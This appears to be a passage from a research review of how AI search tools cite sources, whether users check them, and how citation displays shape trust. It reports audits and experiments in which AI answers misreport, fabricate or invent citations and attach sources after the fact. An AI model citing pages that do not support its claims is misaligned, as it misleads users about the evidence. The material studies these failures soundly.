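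People may also overstate what they do. *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) cites several studies in which how students said they evaluated information was often unrelated to what researchers saw them do. The wording of the question also matters. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a survey by the consultancy EY in which fewer than a third of users said they regularly verified AI-generated content. It also cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. The surveys covered different groups, but the number of people who check "some of the time" is evidently very different from the number who check "regularly".

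*Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a nationally representative UK study that the polling company Ipsos ran for the Association of Online Publishers. Among ChatGPT users, 26% said they would click at least one media link in a response. The figure was 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode.

Publishers earn money from clicks and are using the study to argue that AI is taking their traffic, so they have an interest in low numbers. Yet even these numbers are far above the 1% in the Pew data. People in the Ipsos study also expected to click most in AI Mode, which is where people in Agarwal and Sen's experiment clicked least. The studies took place in different countries, and many participants dropped out of the experiment's AI Mode group, but stated intentions are a poor guide to which design will get people to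 open sources.

### When a check is worth the time

Skipping a check can be a sensible decision. Suppose an answer is wrong with probability *p*, and acting on a wrong answer costs the user an amount *L*. Without a check, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. A check reveals an error, if there is one, with probability *d*, and takes time and effort worth *c*. With the check, the user pays *c* for certain and still suffers the loss when the answer is wrong and the check fails to reveal it, which has a probability of *p* × (1 − *d*). Comparing the two shows that a check pays when

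*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

If an answer has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, an error would lose the user £5, and a check would catch half of all errors, then the check is worth 0.1 × 0.5 × £5, or 25p. For a user who values an hour at £15, a minute also costs 25p. A two-minute check costs 50p, which is more than it is worth, but a fifteen-second check costs about 6p and is worth four times that. The table shows how the longest worthwhile check changes with each quantity. The numbers are illustrative.

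| Situation | *p* | *d* | *L* | Longest check that pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.1 | 0.5 | £5 | 1 minute |
| The user thinks the system is rarely wrong | 0.02 | 0.5 | £5 | 12 seconds |
| The check seldom exposes an error | 0.1 | 0.1 | £5 | 12 seconds |
| A mistake would be expensive | 0.1 | 0.5 | £200 | 40 minutes |

People decide whether to check an answer based on the *p* they perceive, which may be far from the true one. The user in the second row believes that one answer in fifty is wrong. If the true rate is one in ten, a fifteen-second check would be well worth making, but this user would consider it a waste of time.

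Such a belief can persist because people who seldom check seldom discover errors. Some users notice errors but carry on as before. In Ryser and colleagues' survey of 187 chatbot users, most of whom lived in Germany or Switzerland, about two-thirds had come across false but plausible answers, yet 49% said their experience had left their trust unchanged. Reeves reports that almost 40% of daily users of AI Mode finish their search without leaving it, compared with about a quarter of monthly users. Frequent use may make people complacent, or people who already trust AI may use it more.

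The third row applies to the trade association in the aspartame answer. Finding the supporting sentence on the association's page takes a few seconds but has almost no chance of revealing its interest in the claim. A user who finds nothing wrong in a few such checks might reasonably conclude that clicking is pointless.

Users' accounts of their own behaviour fit the fourth row. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 38.9% said that important or high-stakes subjects prompted them to double-check. 79% said it would be important to know that a chatbot lacked confidence when it gave health or medical advice, and 42% said the same for role-playing and games. "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%," one participant told Ryser and colleagues. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees said she would probably skip the sources if she were in a rush, but their survey respondents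 were neutral on average about whether fact-checking takes too much time.

The model also helps explain a pattern that Reeves calls a "trust U-curve". About a third of people in the Ipsos study saw no need to click if they completely distrusted a source, and about a third saw no need if they completely trusted it. Distrust makes *d* small because people expect to learn nothing from opening the source, while trust makes *p* small because they assume the answer is right. That second assumption is risky because readers who trust the World Health Organization will see little reason to open the press release that the aspartame answer misreports.

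The simple version of the model leaves out the cost of rejecting a correct answer after a check. Suppose a careless check leads the user to reject 5% of correct answers, losing £2 each time. If nine answers in ten are correct, the expected cost is 0.9 × 0.05 × £2, or 9p per check, more than a third of the 25p benefit in the example. *The Decision to Verify* cites five experiments in which searching online made people 18–22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true. In its own experiment, consulting another AI system predicted more accurate answers, but ordinary web search did not. People may therefore overestimate the value of a check that feels thorough.

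People's behaviour doesn't follow the formula closely. Participants in *The Decision to Verify* received 10p per question answered, so they had almost nothing to gain financially from searching, but some searched anyway. They may have enjoyed being right or wanted to do the task properly, and *L* would have to include such motives. Warren and colleagues found that the most common reason for verifying, chosen by 58.5%, was to ensure accuracy for one's own information. Most users also don't seem to estimate *p* separately for each answer. The participants who always checked and those who never did were applying a general opinion of chatbots to every question.

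### How much is lack of skill

Perhaps people don't check answers because they don't know how. The Stanford students who judged the College of Pediatricians by its ".org" address had time and a reason to investigate, but most didn't know what to do. If this is the main obstacle, teaching people how to check should remove it.

Brodsky and colleagues tested lessons in lateral reading in a first-year civics course at a large public university in the north-eastern United States that admits students with a wide range of preparation. Four instructors each taught some classes with the lessons (136 students in all) and some that followed the usual syllabus (94 students). Over three class sessions, students learned to look for trusted coverage of a claim, find the original source, and investigate whoever was behind it, for instance by adding "Wikipedia" to a search for the source's name. They then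 had three practice sessions and three online assignments.

Before and after the lessons, every student judged four pieces of online content: an image, a post or video from an advocacy group, a health article and a news story. They rated how much they trusted each one and explained why. An answer earned full marks (4) if the explanation showed lateral reading and the student's judgement was correct. Before the lessons, only 7% of students earned full marks on at least one item. Yet these students correctly answered 74% of questions about how news and advertising work. They knew in general that a message may have an agenda, but they didn't try to find out what it was.

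After the lessons, the taught students earned full marks on an average of 1.07 out of four items, compared with 0.03 for the others. Lack of skill was therefore an obstacle, and a few hours of teaching reduced it. But the taught students still missed full marks on almost three items in four, on average, even though the test asked them to judge trustworthiness and came only a couple of weeks after their last practice. They did best on news stories, where 43.7% earned full marks, and worst on material from advocacy groups, where 14.2% did. The advocacy items most resemble the Calorie Control Council problem.

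Motivation may account for part of the shortfall. The instructors graded the tests on completion alone, so correct answers didn't raise students' grades. Only about a third of students attempted all three online assignments. Those who attempted more scored higher, either because practice helped or because more diligent students both attempted more and scored better. Some students may also have looked something up without mentioning it, since the researchers scored written explanations and did not watch anyone browse. Brodsky and colleagues did not follow the students after the course, so it is unclear whether they kept up the habit unprompted. The researchers also cite an earlier two-lesson pilot that produced modest gains.

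Other evidence shows behaviour changing while skill stays the same. Agarwal and Sen assigned people to groups at random, so both groups should have been equally able to investigate a source, yet hiding the AI Overview raised outside clicks by about 60%. Hovering over a reference takes no training, but the students in Ouyang and Narechania's study mostly didn't do it. Skill matters more after the click, because it makes a check faster, which lowers *c*, and more likely to expose a problem, which raises *d*.

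The times from Wineburg and McGrew's minimum-wage task give a rough idea of how much speed alone helps. Students who traced the site to the public relations firm behind it took about seven minutes on average, while fact-checkers took just under three and a half. At £15 an hour, with *p* at 0.1 and *d* at 0.5, investigating is worthwhile for a student if a mistake would cost more than about £35, and for a fact-checker if it would cost more than about £17. If a mistake would cost only £5, investigating would not be worthwhile even for a fact-checker. If a source note gave the same finding in fifteen seconds, the threshold would fall to £1.25, or to £2.50 if the note exposed only half as many errors as the full investigation.

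## How often cited pages fail to support the answer

Readers who open a cited page often won't find the claim there. Seo and colleagues checked 761,495 citations from ten AI models in spring 2026 and judged that 30.6% did not support the sentence they accompanied. Xu and colleagues examined Google's AI Overviews in the same months and found that the cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims. The figures differ partly because the first audit counted citations and the second counted claims.

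### How an audit works

An auditor splits an answer into claims, pairs each claim with its citations, opens the cited pages and judges whether they support the claim. Xu and colleagues collected 7,583 AI Overviews and used the language model Grok 4.1 Fast to split them into 98,020 claims. Each claim had to state one fact and make sense on its own. For example, "It opened in 1889 and is 330 metres tall" would become "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889" and "The Eiffel Tower is 330 metres tall."

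The measured failure rate depends on how finely an auditor splits an answer. If a sentence makes two claims and the cited page supports only one, an auditor who judges whole sentences counts one failure out of one, while an auditor who judges each claim separately counts one out of two.

The same model then compared each claim with the text of every page the AI Overview cited and gave the claim one of five labels.

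| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim directly | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it only in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict with each other | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page addresses it | 7.0% |

One AI Overview said that the Artemis II spacecraft orbits the Moon, but the cited page said that it would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Another named a website that sold tickets for the Coachella music festival, but none of the pages it cited mentioned that website.

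To check the model's labels, two people re-examined 100 of them. They agreed with 98, and in the other two cases the model had rated the support too highly. The model was less thorough at splitting answers into individual facts. In a sample of 100 AI Overviews, it missed about one fact in six, so it never judged those facts.

### Citation precision and citation recall

Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they accompany. Citation recall is the share of claims that have a supporting citation. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) credits both measures to Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang's *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023).

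In the aspartame answer, the first sentence had no link, the second misreported the page it linked to, and the third matched its page. One of the two links supported its sentence, so citation precision is 50%. One of the three sentences had support, so citation recall is 33%.

If the system deleted the faulty link, precision would rise to 100%, but the answer would still contain the false statement. Recall would stay at 33%, so an auditor needs both numbers. The auditor still couldn't tell from either number that the only supported sentence relies on a trade association.

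Both measures also count trivial and important claims equally. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about how long Gabby, a character in the novel *The Choice*, spends in a coma. The model attached five citations to the words "novel" and "the choice", which only repeated the question, and none to the answer, "three months".

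Liu, Zhang and Liang found in 2023 that citations fully supported only 51.5% of statements, a figure quoted by Seo and colleagues. Three years later, Xu and colleagues reported 89% for AI Overviews. Some of that increase may be real improvement, but the two studies tested different products and divided the text differently. Xu and colleagues also accepted support from any page the answer cited, even if the link beside the claim led elsewhere, so a reader who clicked only that link would find support less often.

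### The CITETRACE audit

Seo and colleagues started from the links, so sentences without a link did not count against a model, and their 30.6% failure rate corresponds to a citation precision of about 69%. Their dataset, CITETRACE, contains 11,200 questions that people posted in 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They chose communities where good answers require expertise and companies have a reason to influence the answers, such as medicine, law, personal finance and home improvement. By contrast, half of Xu and colleagues' searches were about sport.

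They put every question to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity between 26 March and 9 April 2026. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and these companies have since released newer ones. The 112,000 answers contained about 1.27 million citations. A program retrieved the cited page for 63% of the citations. After removing fragments of code and other unusable text, the researchers had 761,495 citations to judge.

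The judge was a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini. It read the cited passage from the answer together with the text of the page and chose one of five verdicts:

- **Supported (61.2%).** The page makes the claim.
- **Amplified (7.1%).** The answer makes the claim more certain or more general than the page does.
- **Contradicted (1.1%).** The page argues the opposite.
- **Misattributed (6.1%).** The page discusses something related, but the claim belongs to a different context.
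- **Fabricated (24.5%).** The claim is not on the page.

Only the last two verdicts count towards the 30.6%. Seo and colleagues left out amplified and contradicted claims because the page contains some form of them, so a reader who checked it could discover the distortion. But the page does not support those claims either, and counting them would raise the failure rate to 38.8%. The aspartame answer, which turned "limited evidence" of cancer into "no evidence", might not have counted as a failure under their definition.

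A claim labelled "fabricated" is missing from the cited page but may still be true. In one example, Grok correctly described the layers of an image-recognition system but linked to a tutorial that didn't mention them. In another, GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4% of people infected with Covid-19 did not die, and linked to a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The judge labelled this claim fabricated because the page did not state the percentage, although readers could calculate it from the page's estimates of 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths.

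The judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 90.5% of 200 test citations. Other parts of the method are less reliable. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, the researchers treated the last two sentences before each link as the cited passage, even if the link was meant to support only the second. They also kept at most 50,000 characters of each page, so a claim that appeared later in a long document could look fabricated. Seo and colleagues describe their failure rates as lower bounds, mainly because their program often failed to retrieve forums and blogs. That argument is persuasive for source quality, but less so for support, because the two-sentence rule and the page limit could have raised that failure rate.

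### Faithful use of sources and good choice of sources

Seo and colleagues scored the suitability of each source separately. The judge assigned every page to one of ten subjects and one of six kinds of publisher, and each combination had a set score from 1 to 5. On medicine, an official institution scores 5, a company 2 and a personal blog 1. On programming, a community forum scores 5. A score of 1 or 2 counts as a failure, and 27.1% of citations failed. The failure rate was 38.3% for pages about medicine, law and finance, and 21.1% for other subjects. Only about half of all citations passed both tests, an estimate made by combining the overlaps that Seo and colleagues report.

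Another audit, using different criteria, produced similar results on source quality. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on AI search, reports that 71.4% to 86.3% of the sources in that audit were credible, depending on the assistant and topic.

The grid rates publishers by type, without any check on the individual publisher. Its "official institution" category includes professional associations, so the American College of Pediatricians, which misled most of the Stanford students, could get the top score on medicine.

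No model did well at both choosing suitable sources and citing pages that supported its answers. The models that chose the best sources tended to make the claims that were hardest to find on the cited pages. GPT-5 took 41.8% of its citations from official institutions, and only 8.0% of its sources were unsuitable, but 42.3% of its citations failed to support the answer. For Claude Haiku 4.5, 12.3% of citations failed to support the answer and 30.1% of sources were unsuitable.

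The Claude figures may be misleading. Seo and colleagues list the "cited_text" field as the passage they extracted from Anthropic's models. In Anthropic's interface, this field holds the excerpt from the cited page, and the sentence that Claude wrote is stored elsewhere. If the judge compared the excerpt with the page it came from, a low failure rate was almost inevitable. The failure rate for the other eight models is about 36%. The trade-off still appears without Claude. Perplexity's and Google's models failed on support less often than OpenAI's and xAI's, but they all chose unsuitable sources more often.

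Part of the explanation may be that blogs tend to answer a question in the asker's own terms, while official documents require the model to combine information or do calculations. The Covid-19 example fits this explanation. Official reports are also often long, so the limit on page length may have disadvantaged the models that cited them.

Seo and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to the companies' search systems, because models from the same company performed similarly. Larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones. When Perplexity's model reasoned before answering, the rate at which cited pages failed to support its answers fell from 34.1% to 18.0%, but its choice of sources hardly changed. xAI's reasoning model showed no such improvement. These systems are closed to outsiders, so the researchers could not hold the search results fixed and test the writing alone.

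### What a single check can find

Suppose an answer has ten citations, each with an independent 30.6% chance of failing. The chance that none fails is 0.694¹⁰, or 2.6%, so 97% of such answers contain at least one failure. Most readers open no links. A reader who opens one at random has only a 30.6% chance of finding a failure, which rises to 67% with three links and 84% with five.

Citation failures are unlikely to be independent in practice. If a search returns poor pages, every sentence based on them may be poorly supported, and a model may cite the same misread page several times. In the extreme case, all the citations would be bad in 30.6% of answers and good in the rest, so checking one citation per answer would identify every bad answer. The chance of finding a failure in a random answer would still be 30.6%, but a citation that passed would be much stronger evidence than under independence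 that the rest of the answer was sound.

Seo and colleagues' data lie between these extremes. For each model, the table compares the share of answers that had at least one citation that failed to support them with the share expected if citations failed independently, given the model's average number of citations.

| Model | Citations per answer | Citations that failed | Answers with a failure, predicted | Answers with a failure, observed |
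|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast (reasoning) | 9.0 | 42.6% | 99% | 91.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.7 | 33.1% | 99% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5 | 5.8 | 42.3% | 96% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.2 | 30.0% | 92% | 64.8% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro (Perplexity) | 6.8 | 18.0% | 74% | 56.4% |

The observed shares are lower in every row, as they would be if failures clustered in certain answers. Some of the gap arises because the number of citations varies between answers, and an answer with only two citations has few chances to fail. Still, more than half of each model's answers contained at least one failure.

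Longer answers make spot checks weaker. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) simulates a reader who samples a few claims from a text and accepts the whole text if all of them have support. If one claim is unsupported and the reader checks three, a text with ten claims passes 70% of the time, compared with 96% for a text with 80 claims. A system could therefore make a false claim harder to catch by surrounding it with true ones.

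Readers are better off checking the claim they intend to act on than picking one at random. For someone deciding whether to drink diet cola during cancer treatment, the sentence about cancer matters much more than the one about managing calories.

### Tests on news

Two tests from 2025 examined how AI systems handle journalism, where a person can say exactly what the source reported. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University published the first, *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, in Columbia Journalism Review in March. The center's researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave eight AI search tools an extract from each article, and asked for its headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose extracts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

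When the tools could not identify the article, they seldom declined to answer and instead gave wrong or speculative answers. Paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than free ones. Some tools invented links, which leaves a reader with nothing to check. Others linked to copies of the article on other sites. A copy may support every word of a claim, but it can hide which newsroom did the reporting. Licensing content to AI companies did not guarantee publishers accurate citation.

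This test measured how well the tools found a source for a known passage, so its results can't be compared directly with failure rates for ordinary answers. It does show that the tools struggled with a task a basic search could handle.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran the second test. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered news questions in 14 languages. They reviewed 2,709 answers from the free versions, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers*. Significant problems affected 45% of the answers, and 81% had at least a minor one. The German broadcaster DW, which took part, reports that 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major factual errors. Gemini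 had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing, according to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*.

The journalists also assessed context and whether an answer separated fact from opinion, so they could mark down an answer for omitting something important, which neither of the 2026 audits could do. But broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences, and the EBU (2025) was pressing regulators to act against the companies whose products it was testing. It was also looking for ways to repeat the research regularly. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the October 2025 figures.

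### Citations attached afterwards

When a cited page does not support a claim, the model may have taken it from another page or from memory. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found support for a notable share of these claims in pages that the systems had retrieved but not cited. In ChatGPT's answers, those claims were almost as accurate as properly cited ones. Claims that no retrieved page supported, which probably came from the model's memory, were less accurate.

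A model can also answer from memory and then look for a page that supports the answer, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. In their example, a model answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany. It may then cite a page that states this, and the citation looks the same as if the model had taken the fact from that page. Or it may match the word "Berlin" and cite a page about the city's nightlife. An audit that checks whether cited pages support the answer would catch only the nightlife citation.

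Systems that write the whole answer before looking for pages work this way by design. To find out whether this also happens when a model has the pages first, Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model Cohere had trained to write cited answers. They collected its answers to questions about Wikipedia articles, picked out short phrases it had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", and added each phrase to the end of a different document. Then they asked the question again. The added phrase carried no information, so a model that relied on the content of its sources should have ignored it.

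When the phrase was in a randomly chosen document, Command R+ cited that document in 12% of the cases where it made the same statement again. The rate was 57% when the phrase was in a document the model had previously identified as relevant but not cited. Wallat and colleagues present this as evidence that up to 57% of citations are post-rationalised, but the figure applies to documents they had altered to attract citations. The rate for ordinary citations could be much lower. They also tested only one model, now more than two years old.

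If a reader only wants to know whether Berlin is the capital of Germany, it hardly matters whether the model searches before or after deciding on its answer, because a reliable page that states the fact is good evidence either way. The order matters more when the evidence is mixed or has changed. A model that remembers aspartame as safe could search for a page that says so and find one from the Calorie Control Council. The page would support the sentence, so the citation would pass an audit of support, but the model would have decided on its answer without considering the cancer agency's classification.

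Readers cannot detect this by reading the cited page. A search log would reveal the simplest cases, in which the system searched only after writing the sentence, but it would not help with a model like Command R+, which had the documents before it began to write. Wallat and colleagues suggest changing the relevant information in a document and checking whether the answer or its reasoning also changes. Developers can run this test, but readers cannot.

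## How the display of citations changes belief and checking

If a cited page contradicts an AI answer, a reader can catch the error only by comparing the two, and the way the citation is displayed affects how much work that takes. With a bare link, the reader has to open the page and find the right paragraph, while an excerpt puts the passage beside the claim. But people may treat citations as a sign that an answer is sound even if they never read the sources, so a more prominent display could increase belief without increasing checking.

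### How products show their sources

The second link in the aspartame answer leads to the Calorie Control Council's statement that aspartame is a "safe and effective choice". The table compares six ways of displaying that source.

| Display | What the reader sees | What it takes to check support |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "2" after the sentence | Open the page and find the passage |
| Source name | "Calorie Control Council" after the sentence | Open the page and find the passage |
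| Hover preview | The page's title and perhaps a few lines of text, when the cursor rests on the number or name | Usually open the page, unless the preview happens to include the passage |
| Side panel | A list of cited pages next to the answer | Work out which page belongs to the sentence, then open it |
| Excerpt | The words "safe and effective choice" below the sentence | Read the excerpt |
| Link to the passage | A number or name that opens the page at the right words | Click, then read the passage in its setting |

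The last design works because a web address can include a few words from a passage, and most browsers will then scroll to that passage and highlight it. If the publisher has reworded the passage, the page opens at the top. Hover previews need a cursor, so people on phones have to tap instead.

Chatbots combine these designs. Ouyang and Narechania compared how nine chatbots displayed sources in July 2025, using 30 questions on sport, politics, geography, science and literature. All nine placed citations inside the text. Six also had a sidebar, and five listed sources at the foot of the answer. Five used numbers, seven showed icons, and seven showed some text about the source. Seven displayed a preview when the user hovered over a citation. Companies have since replaced most of those models and may have changed the displays.

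Citations inside the text are easy to match to a claim, but they clutter the answer. Putting them in a sidebar keeps the answer readable, but people may overlook them. Ouyang and Narechania conclude that no single arrangement is best for every user and task.

They also found that the number of links may not indicate how much evidence supports an answer. When they asked each question five more times in new chats, Claude gave exactly ten references every time, which they attribute to a fixed limit in the product. DeepSeek averaged 2.1, yet its sources scored highest of the nine for authority, a rating of the source's expertise. A difference in the number of links between two products' answers may therefore reflect the companies' settings.

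### What links do to belief

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, measured the effect of links alone by keeping the answers' wording the same. They took Google's AI search answers to nine questions, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and adult vaccines. In spring 2024 they showed the answers to 4,927 US adults, randomly divided into six groups. One group of 785 saw the answers with clickable links, and another of 814 saw them without. Participants rated each answer's accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness on seven-point scales, and Li and Aral averaged the ratings into a trust score.

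Links raised the score by 0.091 points, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The increase is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Links had a statistically significant effect on trust for only three of the nine questions. Their effect was larger among people without a college degree.

Li and Aral also gave the people in the links group some faulty links. For each person, they randomly chose three of seven questions and replaced one link in each answer. The replacement was a broken link for five of the seven questions and a working link to an irrelevant page for the other two. They left the study's two remaining questions out of this test because Google's own answers to them were already wrong. Its answer about fighting inflation, for instance, cited an article about fighting deflation.

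A faulty link lowered trust by 0.021 points, which could easily be chance. The margin of error runs from a loss of about 0.05 to a gain of about 0.01, so one faulty link probably removed no more than about half of the trust that links had added. For irrelevant pages alone, the margin runs from a loss of about 0.14 to a gain of about 0.12, so they could have removed the whole benefit of links without the experiment detecting it. That is a serious gap, because the failures that Seo and colleagues found in three citations out of ten are more like irrelevant pages than broken links.

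People did pay some attention to the links. Those who saw links spent about six seconds longer on each question, although the difference shrank after the first three questions. Even on the first question, where people took the most time, a faulty link had no detectable effect on trust.

The other links in Li and Aral's altered answers were still sound. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested answers whose citations were all irrelevant. Each of the 303 participants typed in ten of their own questions and received answers from GPT-4, cut to three sentences. Some participants saw no citations, while others saw one or five, displayed as numbers that revealed a web address when hovered over. For some participants, the researchers replaced the relevant addresses with random ones taken from earlier participants' questions.

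On a ten-point scale, average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could be due to chance. In a statistical model that controlled for age, education and other characteristics, citations added 0.394 points to trust. When the citations were random, that gain shrank by 0.268 to 0.126, about a third of its original size.

According to the abstract, citations increased trust even when they were random, but the statistical model doesn't test whether the remaining 0.126-point increase differs from zero. The model also treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten of them, so its estimates look more precise than they are.

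The penalty for random citations is hard to explain. People hovered over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one (9.8%), and anyone who didn't hover saw the same citation numbers whether the addresses were relevant or random. Trust would have had to fall by about 2.7 points whenever someone checked to produce the average penalty of 0.268 points. But checked answers with random citations still averaged 7.55, only about half a point below the average for all cited answers. Ding and colleagues also found no significant drop in trust in the answers that followed. Much of the penalty may therefore reflect chance differences between the people in the two groups. If so, an unchecked random citation raised trust about as much as a relevant one.

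Five citations were associated with more checking. Of the 101 people who saw five, 59 hovered over at least one during the experiment, compared with 24 of the 96 who saw one. The longer list may have made some people curious, but five numbers are also easier to hover over by accident.

### Votes for more citations

People who compare two answers seem to favour the one with more citations. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a public website where users typed a question, saw answers from two unnamed AI search systems side by side, and voted for the answer they preferred. They collected 12,652 votes on 13 systems between March and May 2025.

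They analysed the votes with a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from the results of pairwise contests. With an extra term for a feature such as the number of citations, the chance that answer A beats answer B is

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*A − *s*B + β*x*)),

where *s*A and *s*B are the strengths of the two systems, *x* is the difference in the feature on a normalised scale, and β is the effect of that feature on the vote. If β is zero, the feature makes no difference. For the number of citations, β was 0.209. Between two equally strong systems, an answer one unit ahead on citations would therefore win about 55% of the time.

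Miroyan and colleagues then used a language model to judge whether the cited pages supported the answers in about 800 of the conversations. Voters favoured irrelevant citations (β = 0.273) almost as much as supporting ones (β = 0.285). With either value, an answer one unit ahead would have about a 57% chance of winning.

Miroyan and colleagues stress that this is a correlation. Voters also preferred longer answers, and a long, thorough answer may win for other reasons and also contain more citations of both kinds. Still, there is no sign that voters penalized irrelevant citations, so a company that tuned its product to win such votes would have little reason to remove them.

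The voters' apparent preference for more citations is compatible with Ding and colleagues' finding that people trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Ding's participants each saw only one number of citations, so they had nothing to compare it with. A voter who sees two answers together can notice that one has more links, and may prefer it without trusting it more.

Votes also varied slightly with the type of source cited. Answers that cited social media or community blogs tended to get more votes, and those that cited Wikipedia tended to get fewer. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or too old to cover current events. This isn't evidence against using Wikipedia to find out who is behind another site, as the fact-checkers did.

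Showing only a source's icon seems to do little to change how accurate people think an answer is. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, physics or medication. Some screenshots had source icons under the answer. Before learning whether the answer was right, people who saw the icons did not rate its accuracy significantly higher than people who saw no icons or labels did.

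Across all the displays in that experiment, participants rated correct answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy on average and wrong ones 3.63. One of the wrong answers gave a starting dose of a blood pressure drug that was five times too high. Participants saw screenshots and couldn't open the sources, so the experiment shows how little people can tell about accuracy from an answer's appearance, with or without icons.

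### Whether links expose wrong answers

An increase in trust is useful if people trust correct answers more and wrong ones less. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured both. In August 2024, 308 US adults answered eight two-choice questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from an invented chatbot. Half of the answers were wrong, half came with an explanation, and half came with three links. Each person saw all eight combinations once.

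| What the participant saw | Accepted a correct answer | Accepted a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When an answer had no explanation, links reduced overreliance by ten percentage points. Links also reduced underreliance, with people accepting six percentage points more of the correct answers, but that change was not statistically significant on its own. Explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and wrong answers.

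Most AI answers include an explanation, so the last two rows are closest to what people see in practice. In those rows, links reduced overreliance by only about six percentage points, and participants still accepted more than three-quarters of the wrong answers. Overreliance was unusually high because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong.

When participants had links, they clicked at least one in 22% to 28% of cases. People click the sources in Google's AI Overviews much less often, but these participants had agreed not to search the web themselves, so the links were their only outside evidence. The participants had also read in the instructions that they could click the links.

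When a wrong answer came with links and no explanation, people clicked in 27.9% of cases, which is often enough to explain the benefit of ten percentage points. If links helped only when people clicked, people would have had to reject an answer they would otherwise have accepted in 36% of those cases. In their comments, 45 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when the linked pages contradicted it. Another 29 wrote that they had gone against answers without sources, which would also lead them to reject correct ones.

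Links made people more confident as well. When Theta gave a wrong answer and no explanation, participants' confidence in their final answer averaged 4.92 out of 7 without links and 5.43 with them. Some of that confidence was justified because more people had reached the right answer with links, but 68% had still accepted the wrong one.

The quality of the links also matters. Kim and colleagues took their links from Perplexity and found that all were real and relevant and tended to be accurate, so a reader who opened one could discover Theta's mistake. The first link in the aspartame answer would also help, but opening the second, to the trade association's statement, would probably just make the reader more confident.

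### Evidence on the same page

People look at evidence much more often if they don't have to leave the page. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to judge an AI system's verdicts on eight claims taken from fact-checking sites. Each verdict came with the system's certainty as a percentage and two documents in closed boxes that opened in the same window. Two-thirds of participants also saw a written explanation. For each claim, people chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

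In this experiment, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Warren and colleagues compare this with earlier studies in which people clicked links to outside sites 10% to 28% of the time. They point to two products that also show evidence in the chat window: Consensus, a search tool for research, and Google Gemini's "Double-check response" feature.

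The comparison is between separate studies, so the closed boxes may not explain the whole difference. Participants knew they were assessing an AI's fact-checking, which gave them more reason to look at the documents than an ordinary question would. They had up to five minutes per claim and little else to do. The explanations also referred to the documents directly. A fair test would randomly give some people the boxes and others links to the same documents.

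People read less when the system summarised the evidence for them. Among those without a written explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. Readers might likewise treat a quoted excerpt as a substitute for the page. That would be good for readers who would never have opened the page, but worse for those who would otherwise have read it.

Participants in Warren and colleagues' experiment used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. They were much better at rejecting wrong answers than Kim's participants, but they could choose "do more research" whenever they were unsure, while Kim's had to pick an answer. All of Warren's participants could open the documents, so we can't tell from this experiment how many errors the documents helped people catch.

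The interviews in *When Should I Trust This?* suggest why people want excerpts. In March 2025, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29 for an hour each and showed them mock-ups of a conversation about a medication's side effects. In one mock-up, tapping a citation opened a panel with passages from the cited page and a link to it. In another, a button marked "Researched" expanded to show how many sources the chatbot had consulted.

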